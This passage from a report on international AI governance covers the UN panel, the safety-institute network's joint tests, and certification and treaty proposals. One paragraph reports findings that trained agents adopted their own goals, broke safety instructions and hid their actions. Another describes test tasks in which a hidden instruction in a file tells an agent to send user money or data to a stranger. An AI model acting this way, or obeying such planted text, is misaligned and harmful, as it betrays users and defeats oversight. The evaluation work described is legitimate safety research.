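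The Panel's members openly elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Ressa had launched the campaign for binding red lines at the UN only months before, and Bengio helps to run LawZero, which is on the Canadian list of Paris Call signatories. Both are free to hold these views. The Panel makes no policy recommendations, partly to avoid politicising its evidence, but a government that dislikes its findings can now point to the co-chairs' other work.

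The Panel's brief of 21 September on the Hugging Face break-in, published about two months after the event, is the best example so far of what the Panel can contribute. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. According to Bengio, researchers had long warned of three conditions that could together lead to it: a goal that conflicts with what people want, the ability to pursue that goal, and surroundings that allow it. All three conditions were present at OpenAI that summer.

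The experts thought the immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. They were more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. They did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen, but they did not treat this uncertainty as a sign of safety.

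The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could not question OpenAI's staff under oath or examine the agents itself. According to its report, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, it drew on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR's investigation and wider research. A UN body can therefore depend on companies as much as a national institute does, and it may have less access. However, the Panel's experts noted that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern, so an international body that collected reports from all of them could learn things that the British institute cannot.

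UN publicity also overstates how new the Panel is. It calls the Panel's preliminary report of July 2026 the first global, independent scientific assessment of AI, but the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs, appeared a year and a half earlier. The Panel can more fairly claim that the whole Assembly created it and that every member state receives its evidence at the same time.

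### Two days in Geneva

The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss the Panel's findings with companies, researchers and civil society. About 4,000 delegates attended its first full session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. António Guterres said it was the first time that "every country has a seat at the table", according to The Stack.

The Dialogue is about as open as such a meeting can be. The organisers spent six months on consultations and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help with the skills and equipment that a country needs to use and govern AI. Most of the other groups put safety first. Whether a body's results look good or bad may therefore depend on whom it consulted. A safety researcher in London would consider a ban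 on dangerous releases a success, but a minister in a country with few computers might have wanted help with skills and equipment instead.

The Dialogue has produced less of substance. It cannot regulate or enforce anything, and the Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Some participants in the July discussion thought the Geneva talks had given governments in poorer countries their first real chance to shape global AI governance. Others found the talks abstract and could not see where they would lead.

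The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke mainly about AI adoption and economic growth. Klare (2025) reports in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* that the US government had already declared that it would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. The Dialogue can give other countries a voice, but it cannot force the government with the most influence over developers to take their views into account.

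### The 118 excluded states

The argument for a universal forum relies heavily on the finding that 118 countries were party to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) reported this count in September 2024. The initiatives were the AI principles of the OECD and the G20, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's convention, ministerial statements by the G7 and the Global Partnership on AI, and the Bletchley and Seoul texts. Seven countries were party to all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

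| UN regional group | Countries party to none of the seven | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 48 of 54 | 89% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 of 54 | 81% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 of 33 | 76% |
| Eastern Europe | 1 of 23 | 4% |
| Western Europe and others | 0 of 29 | 0% |

The regional gap is striking, but the choice of texts affects the total. The G7 and the G20 are groups that most countries cannot join, and the advisory body left out UN texts, including UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, which all UNESCO members had adopted. The count also measures signatures, and a country can sign a text without having influenced its content.

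People who repeat the figure of 118 countries outside all seven original texts understate how much later texts have changed participation. The World Economic Forum's *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (2025) still cited that figure in October 2025, eight months after about 60 signatories had endorsed the Paris summit statement. Close to 90 countries and organisations then endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Only 75 countries had been party to any of the original seven texts, so New Delhi must have brought in some newcomers, probably at least ten. Including it would lower the count to about 108 or fewer.

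The newcomers joined a text that imposes almost no obligations on them. The old pattern returns in the more specific texts of 2026. Only two of the 20 countries behind the Call for Control are African, and none is in Latin America. At most one African state, Sierra Leone, signed the Paris Call. The ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) found that countries such as India had played an active part in the Paris summit, but that over 100 countries still had no meaningful voice. This claim is less precise than the count of 118, but probably more accurate.

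### Wide membership, speed and substance

| Text or body | States taking part | What they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| UN resolution on the Panel and Dialogue, August 2025 | All 193 members, by consensus | Shared evidence and a forum |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Close to 90, including some organisations | General aims and voluntary initiatives |
| AI Opportunity Partnership, June 2026 | The United States and 34 others | A statement favouring growth |
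| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | 29 | An agreement to found a body that China proposed |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | 20 and the European Commission | A request for mandatory testing and a possible new institution |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six to nine | Political promises on testing and accountability |

The widest agreements in the table are the vaguest about safety, but small groups also soften their demands. The Call for Control's organisers chose not to ask for a slowdown or a pause in AI development, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). Stubb would personally like a UN institution similar to the IAEA, but he left the institution's form open because some governments distrust the UN and he hopes the United States and China will join.

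An organization with wide membership can work quickly if governments delegate the work to a smaller group. All 193 members could take part in creating the Panel, and its 40 experts published their preliminary report less than five months after they were appointed. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change takes six or seven years to complete each assessment cycle, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, partly because it reviews its drafts so extensively. The AI experts worked faster by skipping some of this review. Governments would be much less willing to let 40 people set limits on models than to let them write a report.

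The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recommends that universal bodies do some jobs and small coalitions do others that need speed, shared aims or technical skill. This division makes sense for evidence and testing, since the UN panel can explain a risk to every government while a few institutes work out how to measure it. The paper also warns that governments may choose the forum they like best or set up rival ones. Within a few weeks in the summer of 2026, the United States and China each gathered about 30 countries around a different approach to AI.

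### What Kenya's seat has brought

Kenya is a good test of whether taking part brings influence, because it has joined far more international AI initiatives than most African countries have. It endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and in November 2024 it helped found the Network of institutes, although it had no institute comparable with Britain's. It took part in the G7's discussions at Évian in June 2026 as a partner country, and in September President William Ruto signed the Call for Control.

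A seat brings influence if its holder changes some decision. One hint of such influence is in the Call, whose signatories want countries "across all regions" to have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation, according to the President of the Republic of Finland. This is close to what governments asked for in Geneva, and Kenya or South Africa may have insisted on it. The Nordic organisers may equally have included it to attract African signatures, and outsiders cannot tell which happened without seeing the drafts.

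Kenya's support was useful to the organisers because a group of rich countries that wants to speak for humanity needs signatures from elsewhere. A government can withhold its signature until it gets something in return, but Ruto does not seem to have obtained much. The signatories promised no money, trained evaluators or access to test results. Nick Moes of The Future Society welcomed the Call but said that governments would have to commit diplomatic, political and financial resources to it, according to Radio Generation's *Kenya joins 20 nations in demanding stronger AI safeguards* (2026).

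Kenya would also struggle to use a stronger position. The UN panel found that most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models "or to participate meaningfully in their governance", as quoted in The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI*. A Kenyan delegate at a meeting on test methods can ask good questions but must rely on answers from people who have run the tests. The panel does not represent Kenya either. It has members from Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Uganda, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), and apparently none from Kenya, though even a Kenyan member would not represent the government.

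In the same week as the Call, Kenya signed a joint declaration with Anthropic on responsible AI and research. According to *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (Whitehead, 2026), the company had named Kenya in a report on threats only days earlier. A direct agreement with a developer might bring Kenya practical help sooner than a declaration among governments. But Anthropic can set the terms of that help, and Kenya has little to bargain with.

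Kenya's record suggests that a seat gives a country information, contacts and some chance to affect the wording of a text. There is no clear sign yet that Kenya's seat has changed how anyone tests or releases a model. The same is true for most of the European countries that signed the Call, so Kenya's difficulty is only partly due to being poor or African.

### Whether a small club can earn the right

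Defenders of small groups can accept most of this and reply that people need protection more than they need a seat at the negotiations. If ten capable governments prevented a disaster, a Kenyan would benefit as much as a Canadian. Scharpf treats good results as a source of legitimacy in their own right, and Buchanan and Keohane also count an institution's benefits toward its legitimacy.

The ozone agreements support this reply. About two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and every UN member later joined, though not because of results alone. In 1990 the members created a fund to help poorer countries replace the harmful chemicals, and they gave richer and poorer countries equal seats on the committee that runs it. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

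A club whose right to set rules rests on its results has little other claim to that right when the results are poor. The Basel Committee, for example, which central bankers from a small group of rich countries founded in the 1970s, wrote safety rules for banks that more than 100 countries adopted. Its main claim to authority was its members' expertise. The financial crisis of 2008 badly damaged that claim, and in 2009 the committee admitted China, India, Brazil and the remaining G20 countries.

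For AI, the absence of a catastrophe would be weak evidence of success. Even if the true risk were 45% a year, there would still be about a 5% chance of five quiet years in a row (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Five such years would therefore rule out only very high risks, and the club might have had nothing to do with them. Better evidence would come from things that happen more often:

- When a company in a member country causes an incident abroad, the government affected hears about it within days, even if it is not a member.
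- A member delays or changes the release of a model by one of its own companies because of the club's tests.
- Independent testers repeat a sample of the club's work and get similar results.
- The club tests for problems that non-members have raised, such as safeguards that fail in Swahili, and shares what it finds with them.

By these measures, the existing clubs have few visible successes. Australia belongs to the Network but did not learn promptly of the Medicare break-in, and it is hard to name a release that any group of governments has stopped. The clubs have had only a few years, and some of their best work may be secret, but they cannot expect outsiders to respect them for successes they do not disclose.

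Outsiders' willingness to adopt the club's methods would be more ambiguous evidence. If Kenya tried both a British test and a Chinese one and chose the British one, that would be some evidence of the British test's quality. But if the British test were the only one available, Kenya's use of it would mainly show that Kenya had no choice. This is why Buchanan and Keohane did not accept the consent of weak states as sufficient for legitimacy.

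## Joining national institutes together: networks and treaty proposals

Since November 2024, a network of ten members, including Kenya and Britain, has linked national institutes without a treaty and tried to write tests jointly. Kenya would have more reason to trust a British test if Kenyan officials had helped write it. Some researchers want to go further by tying national institutes to binding rules, so that a failed test in one country would have consequences in others.

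### How officials cooperate without a treaty

Anne-Marie Slaughter, one of the scholars who developed the scale of obligation, precision and delegation, explained the first approach in *A New World Order* (2004). She argued that lower-level officials who do the same job in different countries do much of the real work between states, although diplomats tend to treat a state as a single actor that deals with others through its foreign ministry. For example, a banking supervisor who worries about a foreign bank can call the supervisor in that bank's home country without going through an ambassador.

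Slaughter distinguished these networks by purpose. In an information network, officials share what they know and learn from each other's mistakes. In an enforcement network, they help each other catch offenders, as when one country's financial regulator collects evidence for another's. In a harmonisation network, they align their countries' rules. She thought such networks could deal with global problems without a world government, because the officials keep their powers at home and answer to their own governments.

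She also took seriously the complaints that experts may settle matters no parliament has debated, and that officials from rich countries dominate. Another weakness emerged later. Before 2008, members of the Basel Committee, one of her main examples, had put too much faith in banks' own estimates of risk, and regular contact with each other did not correct the mistake.

A network has only the powers its members bring to it. Banking supervisors can agree on a rule in Basel and then order banks at home to obey it. Most AI institutes cannot order a company to do anything, so they may learn more by working together, but they gain no authority.

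### The Network's members and mandate

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) points out that this list closely follows the signatories of the Seoul Statement of Intent. Kenya had not signed the statement, while Germany and Italy had signed it but take part in the network only through the EU.

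The members' mission statement, published by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), speaks for institutes and government offices rather than for states, much as Slaughter's theory would predict. They planned to work on four things:

- research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI
- common practices for testing, including joint tests
- shared approaches to interpreting test results
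- help for countries in all regions to take part

The institutes "intend" and "plan" to do this, mostly "as appropriate" and always in line with their national mandates, so a member that never shared a result could still claim to have kept its word. They also had no agreed way to admit members or make decisions. Adan and colleagues described the Network as "a gathering of various different entities rather than itself an entity".

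In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Politics was probably also a factor, since the British and American institutes had both dropped "safety" from their names earlier that year.

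The Network's stated purpose changed along with its name. In 2024 the institutes described their work as helping governments understand risks and suggesting ways to reduce them. The new description is about measuring what AI systems can do, and ministers now justify the work mainly by saying that people will adopt AI more readily if they trust it. A government that dislikes regulation can more easily support this narrower purpose, which may have helped keep the United States in the Network.

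### The first joint test

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests on Meta's Llama-3.1 405B, which anyone could download, to find out whether three competent teams would get the same score. They used public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and deliberately chose some that were too easy to reveal much about the model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the results.

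The three institutes got different results from the same model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The American institute measured 96.4% correct answers, the British 94.8% and the Singaporean 89.9%. All three had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams had used the same examples. After exchanging code and reading the model's answers together, they traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and in how long they let the model reason.

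Once the teams had fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so the unchanged model gained about 83 correct answers. The American and British scores still differed by 1.6 points, but chance may explain this, since the gap is only about twice the statistical error expected with so few problems.

On the second benchmark, SQuAD2.0, the model had to answer questions about a short text and recognise when the text did not contain the answer. The teams reported an F1 score, which combines precision (P), the share of the model's answer that is right, with recall (R), the share of the right answer that the model gives:

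F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

If the right answer is "Paris, France" and the model writes only "Paris", precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.67. The teams averaged the F1 scores over all the questions and expressed the result as a percentage.

| Institute | Worked examples | Instructions to the model | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | None | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 |
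| Singapore | Four | Basic | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | None | Basic | 73.3 |

This time the scores differed because the Americans had spent extra time adjusting their instructions to get the best out of the model, while the other two teams had kept theirs simple. No team had made a mistake. The American score is a better guide to what a skilled user could achieve, and the British score to what a casual user would see, so a government that received only one of them could easily misread it.

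Only the American institute ran the third benchmark, a set of general-knowledge questions in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili, but the testers had given it worked examples only in English, which may have widened the gap. The members concluded that they needed native speakers.

### Testing in more languages

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, which tested whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The evaluation report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), covers two open-weight models, ten languages and more than 6,000 translated prompts. The strength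 of the safeguards varied with the language and the kind of harm. The reliability of the AI model that graded the answers varied in the same way, so people who spoke the language had to check its grades.

The third exercise, whose results came out in July 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led one part, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the other, on cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

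Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe the Singaporean part in *International Joint Testing Exercise*. The institutes put together 79 tasks on fraud and 79 on leaks. Most came from public benchmarks, but Kenya wrote ten of its own. Some tasks openly asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others the request was innocent, but a file contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. Others were easy to get wrong, for instance because two people in the address book had the same name.

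The institutes translated the tasks from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Two models, one large and closed and one smaller and open, acted as agents, using simulated tools to prevent real-world harm. Two other models graded what they did, and human speakers of each language checked the grades. The institutes did not name the models because they were mainly interested in the method.

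Their main measure was the pass rate, the share of all tasks that people marked as a pass. As written, this measure counts tasks that nobody could judge against the agent. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks and fails 30, and technical faults make the other 10 impossible to judge. Its pass rate is 60%, but it passed 67% of the tasks that anyone could judge. If faults are more common in Telugu than in English, the agent will look less safe in Telugu even if it behaves equally well. An agent can also fail by refusing a harmless request, so a low pass rate may mean that it is dangerous or merely unhelpful.

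Singapore ran most of these tests and sent the results to the others for checking, although France and South Korea also tried their own variations. This avoided the problem of 2024, when three teams' software produced three different scores. It also made the results less independent, because an error in the Singaporean software could have affected every country's figures.

The United States helped lead the first exercise but was not listed as a participant in the second or third. It remains a member of the Network, and much of the Network's later guidance builds on a NIST document.

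### The guidance of 2026

In February 2026 the members published a list of points they agreed on. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* includes advice to decide in advance what a test is for, report uncertainty and describe methods so that others can repeat them. The members had not agreed on whether every test should start from a theory of how a model could cause harm, or on how much evaluators should publish.

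They turned part of this list into fuller guidance around a meeting in Seoul that July. *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) is for outside evaluators who run existing tests and grade the answers with software. Its most useful advice applies directly to the American and British gap of 2024. Evaluators comparing models should always score the answers in the same way. Whether they should also give each model the same instructions depends on what they want to know. An evaluator who wants to find the most a model can do may need to tailor the instructions to it, and should record every change.

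The guidance does not cover most of the tests that address what governments fear, including attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of whether a model helps people carry out a harmful task, and tests of how likely a model is to misbehave. It also excludes tests of agents, such as the British institute's simulated attack on a company network, although the institutes think many of the same practices apply. The AI Security Institute reports that the members will give agents particular attention in their next guidance.

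The guidance also does not cover how to interpret results, which the members had listed among their aims in 2024. Two institutes could follow all of the guidance, obtain the same score and still disagree about whether the model was too dangerous to release. The omission is understandable because the question is partly political, but any binding rule would have to include an answer.

### Britain's agreements with three partners

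Britain has also made separate arrangements with other governments. On 25 May 2026 it signed a memorandum of understanding with Australia, which was still setting up its institute. They aim to share information on AI capabilities and risks, do joint research and support the Network, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* adds that the agreement will "open the door" to staff exchanges.

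In October Britain and Canada renewed their 2024 partnership. They promised to work on compatible security standards, hold regular exchanges about frontier models and explore coordinated evaluations, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer (2026). They will also share more information, if necessary through the secure channels of the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. This information sharing could be the most valuable part of the partnership, because the most alarming test results are often too sensitive to publish.

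The two countries also said in October that they would explore staff exchanges. They had already promised in 2024, in the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership*, to put measures in place for exchanges and secondments. They may now have something more ambitious in mind, or little may have come of the first promise.

Norway's arrangement with Britain, which ministers signed on 12 November, is the loosest. The ministers "committed to explore" cooperation in areas including computing infrastructure and defence. Britain's institute and AI Norway would share good practice in testing and knowledge of what advanced models can do. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* states that it creates no rights or obligations in international or domestic law. But the arrangement does bring in a country outside the Network.

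The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026) shows more fully what such memorandums contain. It gave the two governments 30 days to name the officials in charge and 180 days to write a work plan. Neither has to spend any money, and the memorandum does not authorise either to share classified information. They will settle disputes by talking, and either can leave with six months' notice.

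None of the published terms would have obliged anyone to tell Australia sooner about the Medicare break-in. They do give Australian officials a contact in London who may know the model involved. The partners would learn less if Britain lost its access to new models again, because much of what they hope to get from the British institute depends on that access.

### What membership does not guarantee

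Britain and the United States both belonged to the Network, but this did not stop the White House from interrupting Britain's access to new models in September 2026. The interruption broke no promise between the two countries.

Governments can also change their minds about the Network itself. *Safer together*, a 2024 article based on work by The Future Society, warned that political shifts could stop institutes from cooperating. The harm would be especially great if each institute had specialised, for example in incidents or safeguards, and relied on the others for the rest. Joe Biden's administration hosted the founding meeting in November 2024, two weeks after Donald Trump won the presidential election. Trump's officials have kept the United States in the Network, which suggests that a technical group with no powers can survive a change of government, though a binding group might not have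 survived this one.

China has never been a member of the network. The institutes can test Chinese models that anyone may download, but they cannot test them before release or ask Chinese developers what went wrong after an accident. Chinese officials also have little reason to trust methods they had no part in designing. The dialogue between the United States and China may partly fill this gap, but the other nine members do not take part in it.

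### Tiers and a secretariat

Adan and colleagues proposed dealing with China through different levels of membership. Countries with established institutes would be core members, which could vote, lead working groups and see everything the group shares. Countries just beginning work on AI safety would be associate members, which could join working groups and see some of the shared material but could not vote. Companies, universities and international organisations could take part in particular projects as observers.

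China could then join as an associate, or Chinese laboratories and scientists could become observers without their government. American officials might be more willing to discuss test methods with the Shanghai AI Laboratory than to give the Chinese state a vote. But China, as one of the two leading AI powers, might well refuse a lower rank than Singapore's. Strict rules would also make Kenya only an associate, even though it is a founding member and wrote part of the third test.

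Adan and colleagues advised against giving the whole Network access to unreleased models. Companies would hesitate to send secrets to ten governments, some with weaker computer security than others, and the Network cannot make them cooperate. The advice seems right for now, but most members will continue to depend on what Britain and the United States choose to tell them.

The Network also lacks a proper secretariat, an office that organises meetings and keeps the work going between them. Adan and colleagues suggested a small one with permanent British and American members and one to three others in rotation. By late 2026 a permanent American seat looks less sensible than it did in 2024, given the American center's troubles. *Safer together* sets out three other models:

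| Where the secretariat sits | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| It moves from country to country | Every member gets a turn at setting priorities | Priorities shift and staff lose experience |
| It stays in one country | Stable staff and long-term plans | Others may suspect the host of serving itself |
| An international organisation such as the UN or OECD hosts it | Wider reach and shared funding | Slow procedures and less attention to frontier risks |

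The members chose something close to the second model when they made Britain coordinator. This was probably the quickest choice, because Britain had the money and staff. But the British government also wants to lead on global rules. Burnham told the UN in September that Britain could be an "honest broker" for a single set of standards on frontier AI, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. If Britain both coordinates the testers and brokers the rules, it might struggle to convince others that it keeps the two roles apart.

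Others would connect the Network to a body that represents every country. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, proposes linking the institutes' work to the UN's scientific panel so that more countries help decide what to measure. The panel could request tests in languages or on problems that the ten members have neglected. The institutes would still do the testing, so this would not slow them down much, but they would have to take requests from a body that does not fund them.

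### Certifying whole countries

A better-organised Network would still depend on voluntary cooperation. Robert Trager and colleagues' *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) uses civil aviation as a model for giving national oversight some international force.

In 1944 governments agreed to create the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets minimum safety standards. Each country licenses and inspects its own airlines, and ICAO's auditors check whether the country's aviation authority does this properly. The auditors do not check every aircraft, and they cannot ground one. Enforcement comes mainly from other countries, which can refuse flights. In May 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) concluded that Mexico's regulator did not meet ICAO's standards. Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States until the FAA restored Mexico's rating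 in September 2023.

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would treat AI in a similar way. Its member states would set minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI as agreement on the risks grew. National regulators would license and test companies, probably with help from institutes like Britain's. The organisation would audit countries, not companies or their models. A country would pass if it had adequate rules and enforced them.

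A country that failed would lose its certificate, and other members could then ban imports of goods made using its AI and stop selling it specialised equipment such as advanced chips. Trager and colleagues suggest that a country might have to adopt both measures to be certified itself. This would make it hard for members to leave the punishment to others.

The pressure to join would grow with the number of members. Suppose, for illustration, that lax rules are worth 2 to a country and all its exports are worth 10. By staying outside, it could lose all its sales to members, so it does better by joining once they buy more than 20% of its exports. Five small countries probably could not reach that share, but the EU and the United States together would for many exporters.

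The design would protect company secrets better than having inspectors test models, because international auditors would mostly read laws and question officials. It would also give institutes a clear place within a binding system. Many governments, including those of Britain and the United States, would have to change their laws before they could pass an audit. The EU is probably the closest to passing.

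It would be hard to decide which goods to ban. A car's braking software may contain an AI model, but its engineers may also have used a chatbot to write ordinary code, which no customs officer could detect. Exporters might also challenge the bans at the World Trade Organization, although its rules allow exceptions for health and national security. The system would not cover military AI, and even a country with good laws and competent staff could miss a dangerous model.

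### A treaty with the power to pause

In *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten focus on individual models. They review proposals made since 2023 and recommend a conditional AI safety treaty. Its members could continue development when they joined, but would agree in advance that it must pause if testers found the risks unacceptable.

The treaty would set a threshold in computing power, and any developer who trained a model above it would come under strict oversight. Training compute is easy to estimate for most language models. It is roughly six times the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, multiplied by the number of tokens in its training text. Llama-3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

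6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The model that three institutes tested for practice in 2024 had already taken almost four times that many. A treaty would probably need a higher threshold to avoid covering too many models, but it would also have to lower the threshold as training methods improved. If the computing power needed for the same result halved each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take only about 3 × 10²⁴ in five years.

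Above the threshold, auditors would examine the model, the developer's protection against theft and how the developer manages risk. An international network of institutes would oversee these audits and could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable. In Slaughter's terms, an information network would become an enforcement network. The order would apply to a developer, so the developer's government would need a law to enforce it. Scholefield and colleagues also discuss verification and incentives for states, but under their proposal a government that protected a disobedient company would not automatically face a penalty as definite as the trade bans that Trager and colleagues propose.

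The condition makes the treaty easier to sign. A government that thinks dangerous AI is very unlikely can assume the pause will probably never happen, while a more worried one gets a promise of a pause if one is needed. If a country would lose C from a pause and puts the chance of one at q, its expected loss is qC. A sceptical government with a q of 1% therefore expects to lose only 1% of C by joining, even if C is enormous.

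But when the institutes do find an alarming model, q suddenly rises close to 1, and the government must bear the full burden of keeping its promise. The same model may also offer a great military or economic advantage. The government might then decide that the testers were wrong, or that only its own national laboratory could be trusted with the model. Because the promise is weakest when the world needs it, states would have to agree on the treaty's penalties and checks well in advance.

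Today's institutes are far from having such authority. They would need a legal right to enter companies and test their models, because a company that now cooperates voluntarily might stop if the testers could halt its most valuable project. Several would also need many more staff. The Network's guidance does not yet cover tests of agents, let alone which results should lead to a pause.

### If a powerful state refuses to join

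Certification could work quite well against a small or medium-sized country that stays outside. Its companies would lose customers, and its government could help them win those customers back by passing better laws. The conditional treaty alone would do less, since no institute could order a pause in a country that had never accepted its authority.

The United States would be a much harder case for both designs. If it refused certification, members would have to stop buying goods that depend on American AI, which would hurt them badly. They would also have few advanced chips to offer or withhold, because American companies design most of them. Under the conditional treaty, members could end up pausing their own developers while OpenAI and Anthropic carried on, which Japan or France would have little reason to accept.

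China's refusal would be easier to manage if the United States had joined, because the two countries trade a great deal and the United States already restricts chip sales to China. But chips could persuade China only if it could expect to receive them after passing an audit. A certificate would be worth much less to China if the current restrictions stayed in place.

States could try to avoid accepting legal limits while their rivals stay free by agreeing that a treaty takes effect only when every important country has ratified it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs the ratification of 44 named states, so any one of them can hold it up for everyone. Thirty years later it is still not in force, because several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Certification avoids this difficulty, since a small group can start and hope that its market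 attracts others.

### If two institutes disagree

Certification can tolerate disagreement because the auditors approve a country's way of making decisions, not each decision. Aviation works this way. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed for the second time, on 10 March 2019, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March and the EU on 12 March. The American authority, which had certified it, did not ground it until 13 March. The regulators also disagreed about when it was safe again. American airlines resumed flights at the end of 2020, but Chinese airlines waited until January 2023.

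Each country could protect its own passengers in the meantime, but a ban on an AI model may not protect people so well. If Japan banned a model as dangerous but Canada allowed a company to release it, a criminal in Canada could still use it to attack a hospital in Osaka. Japan's ban would achieve even less if the company published the model for anyone to download.

The conditional treaty needs a single answer, so its members would have to decide how many institutes must agree to a pause. Suppose three institutes test a model. Each has a 70% chance of recognising a dangerous model and a 5% chance of judging a safe one dangerous, and their errors are independent.

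| Institutes needed for a pause | Chance of pausing a dangerous model | Chance of pausing a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 97% | 14% |
| Two of three | 78% | 0.7% |
| All three | 34% | 0.01% |

A state that fears catastrophe would prefer the first rule, and a state with a large AI industry would probably prefer the last. The rules would differ less in practice than they appear to, because institutes that share methods will often make the same mistakes. Governments may also pressure their institutes, and a rule requiring all three to agree would let any one government protect its own company.

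The SQuAD2.0 results show how easily institutes could disagree in good faith. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model in the same two months, but if a score above 80 had required a pause, only the American institute would have called for one.

A compromise might let any institute order a short pause, perhaps two weeks, but require a majority to extend it. The testers could use the time to compare their work, as the three teams did in 2024 when they exchanged code and read the model's answers together. Sharing was easy then because the test used school mathematics and a model that anyone could download. If the disagreement were about biological weapons, the model's answers might be classified, and two institutes with an agreement like the one between Australia and Canada would need a separate arrangement before sharing them.
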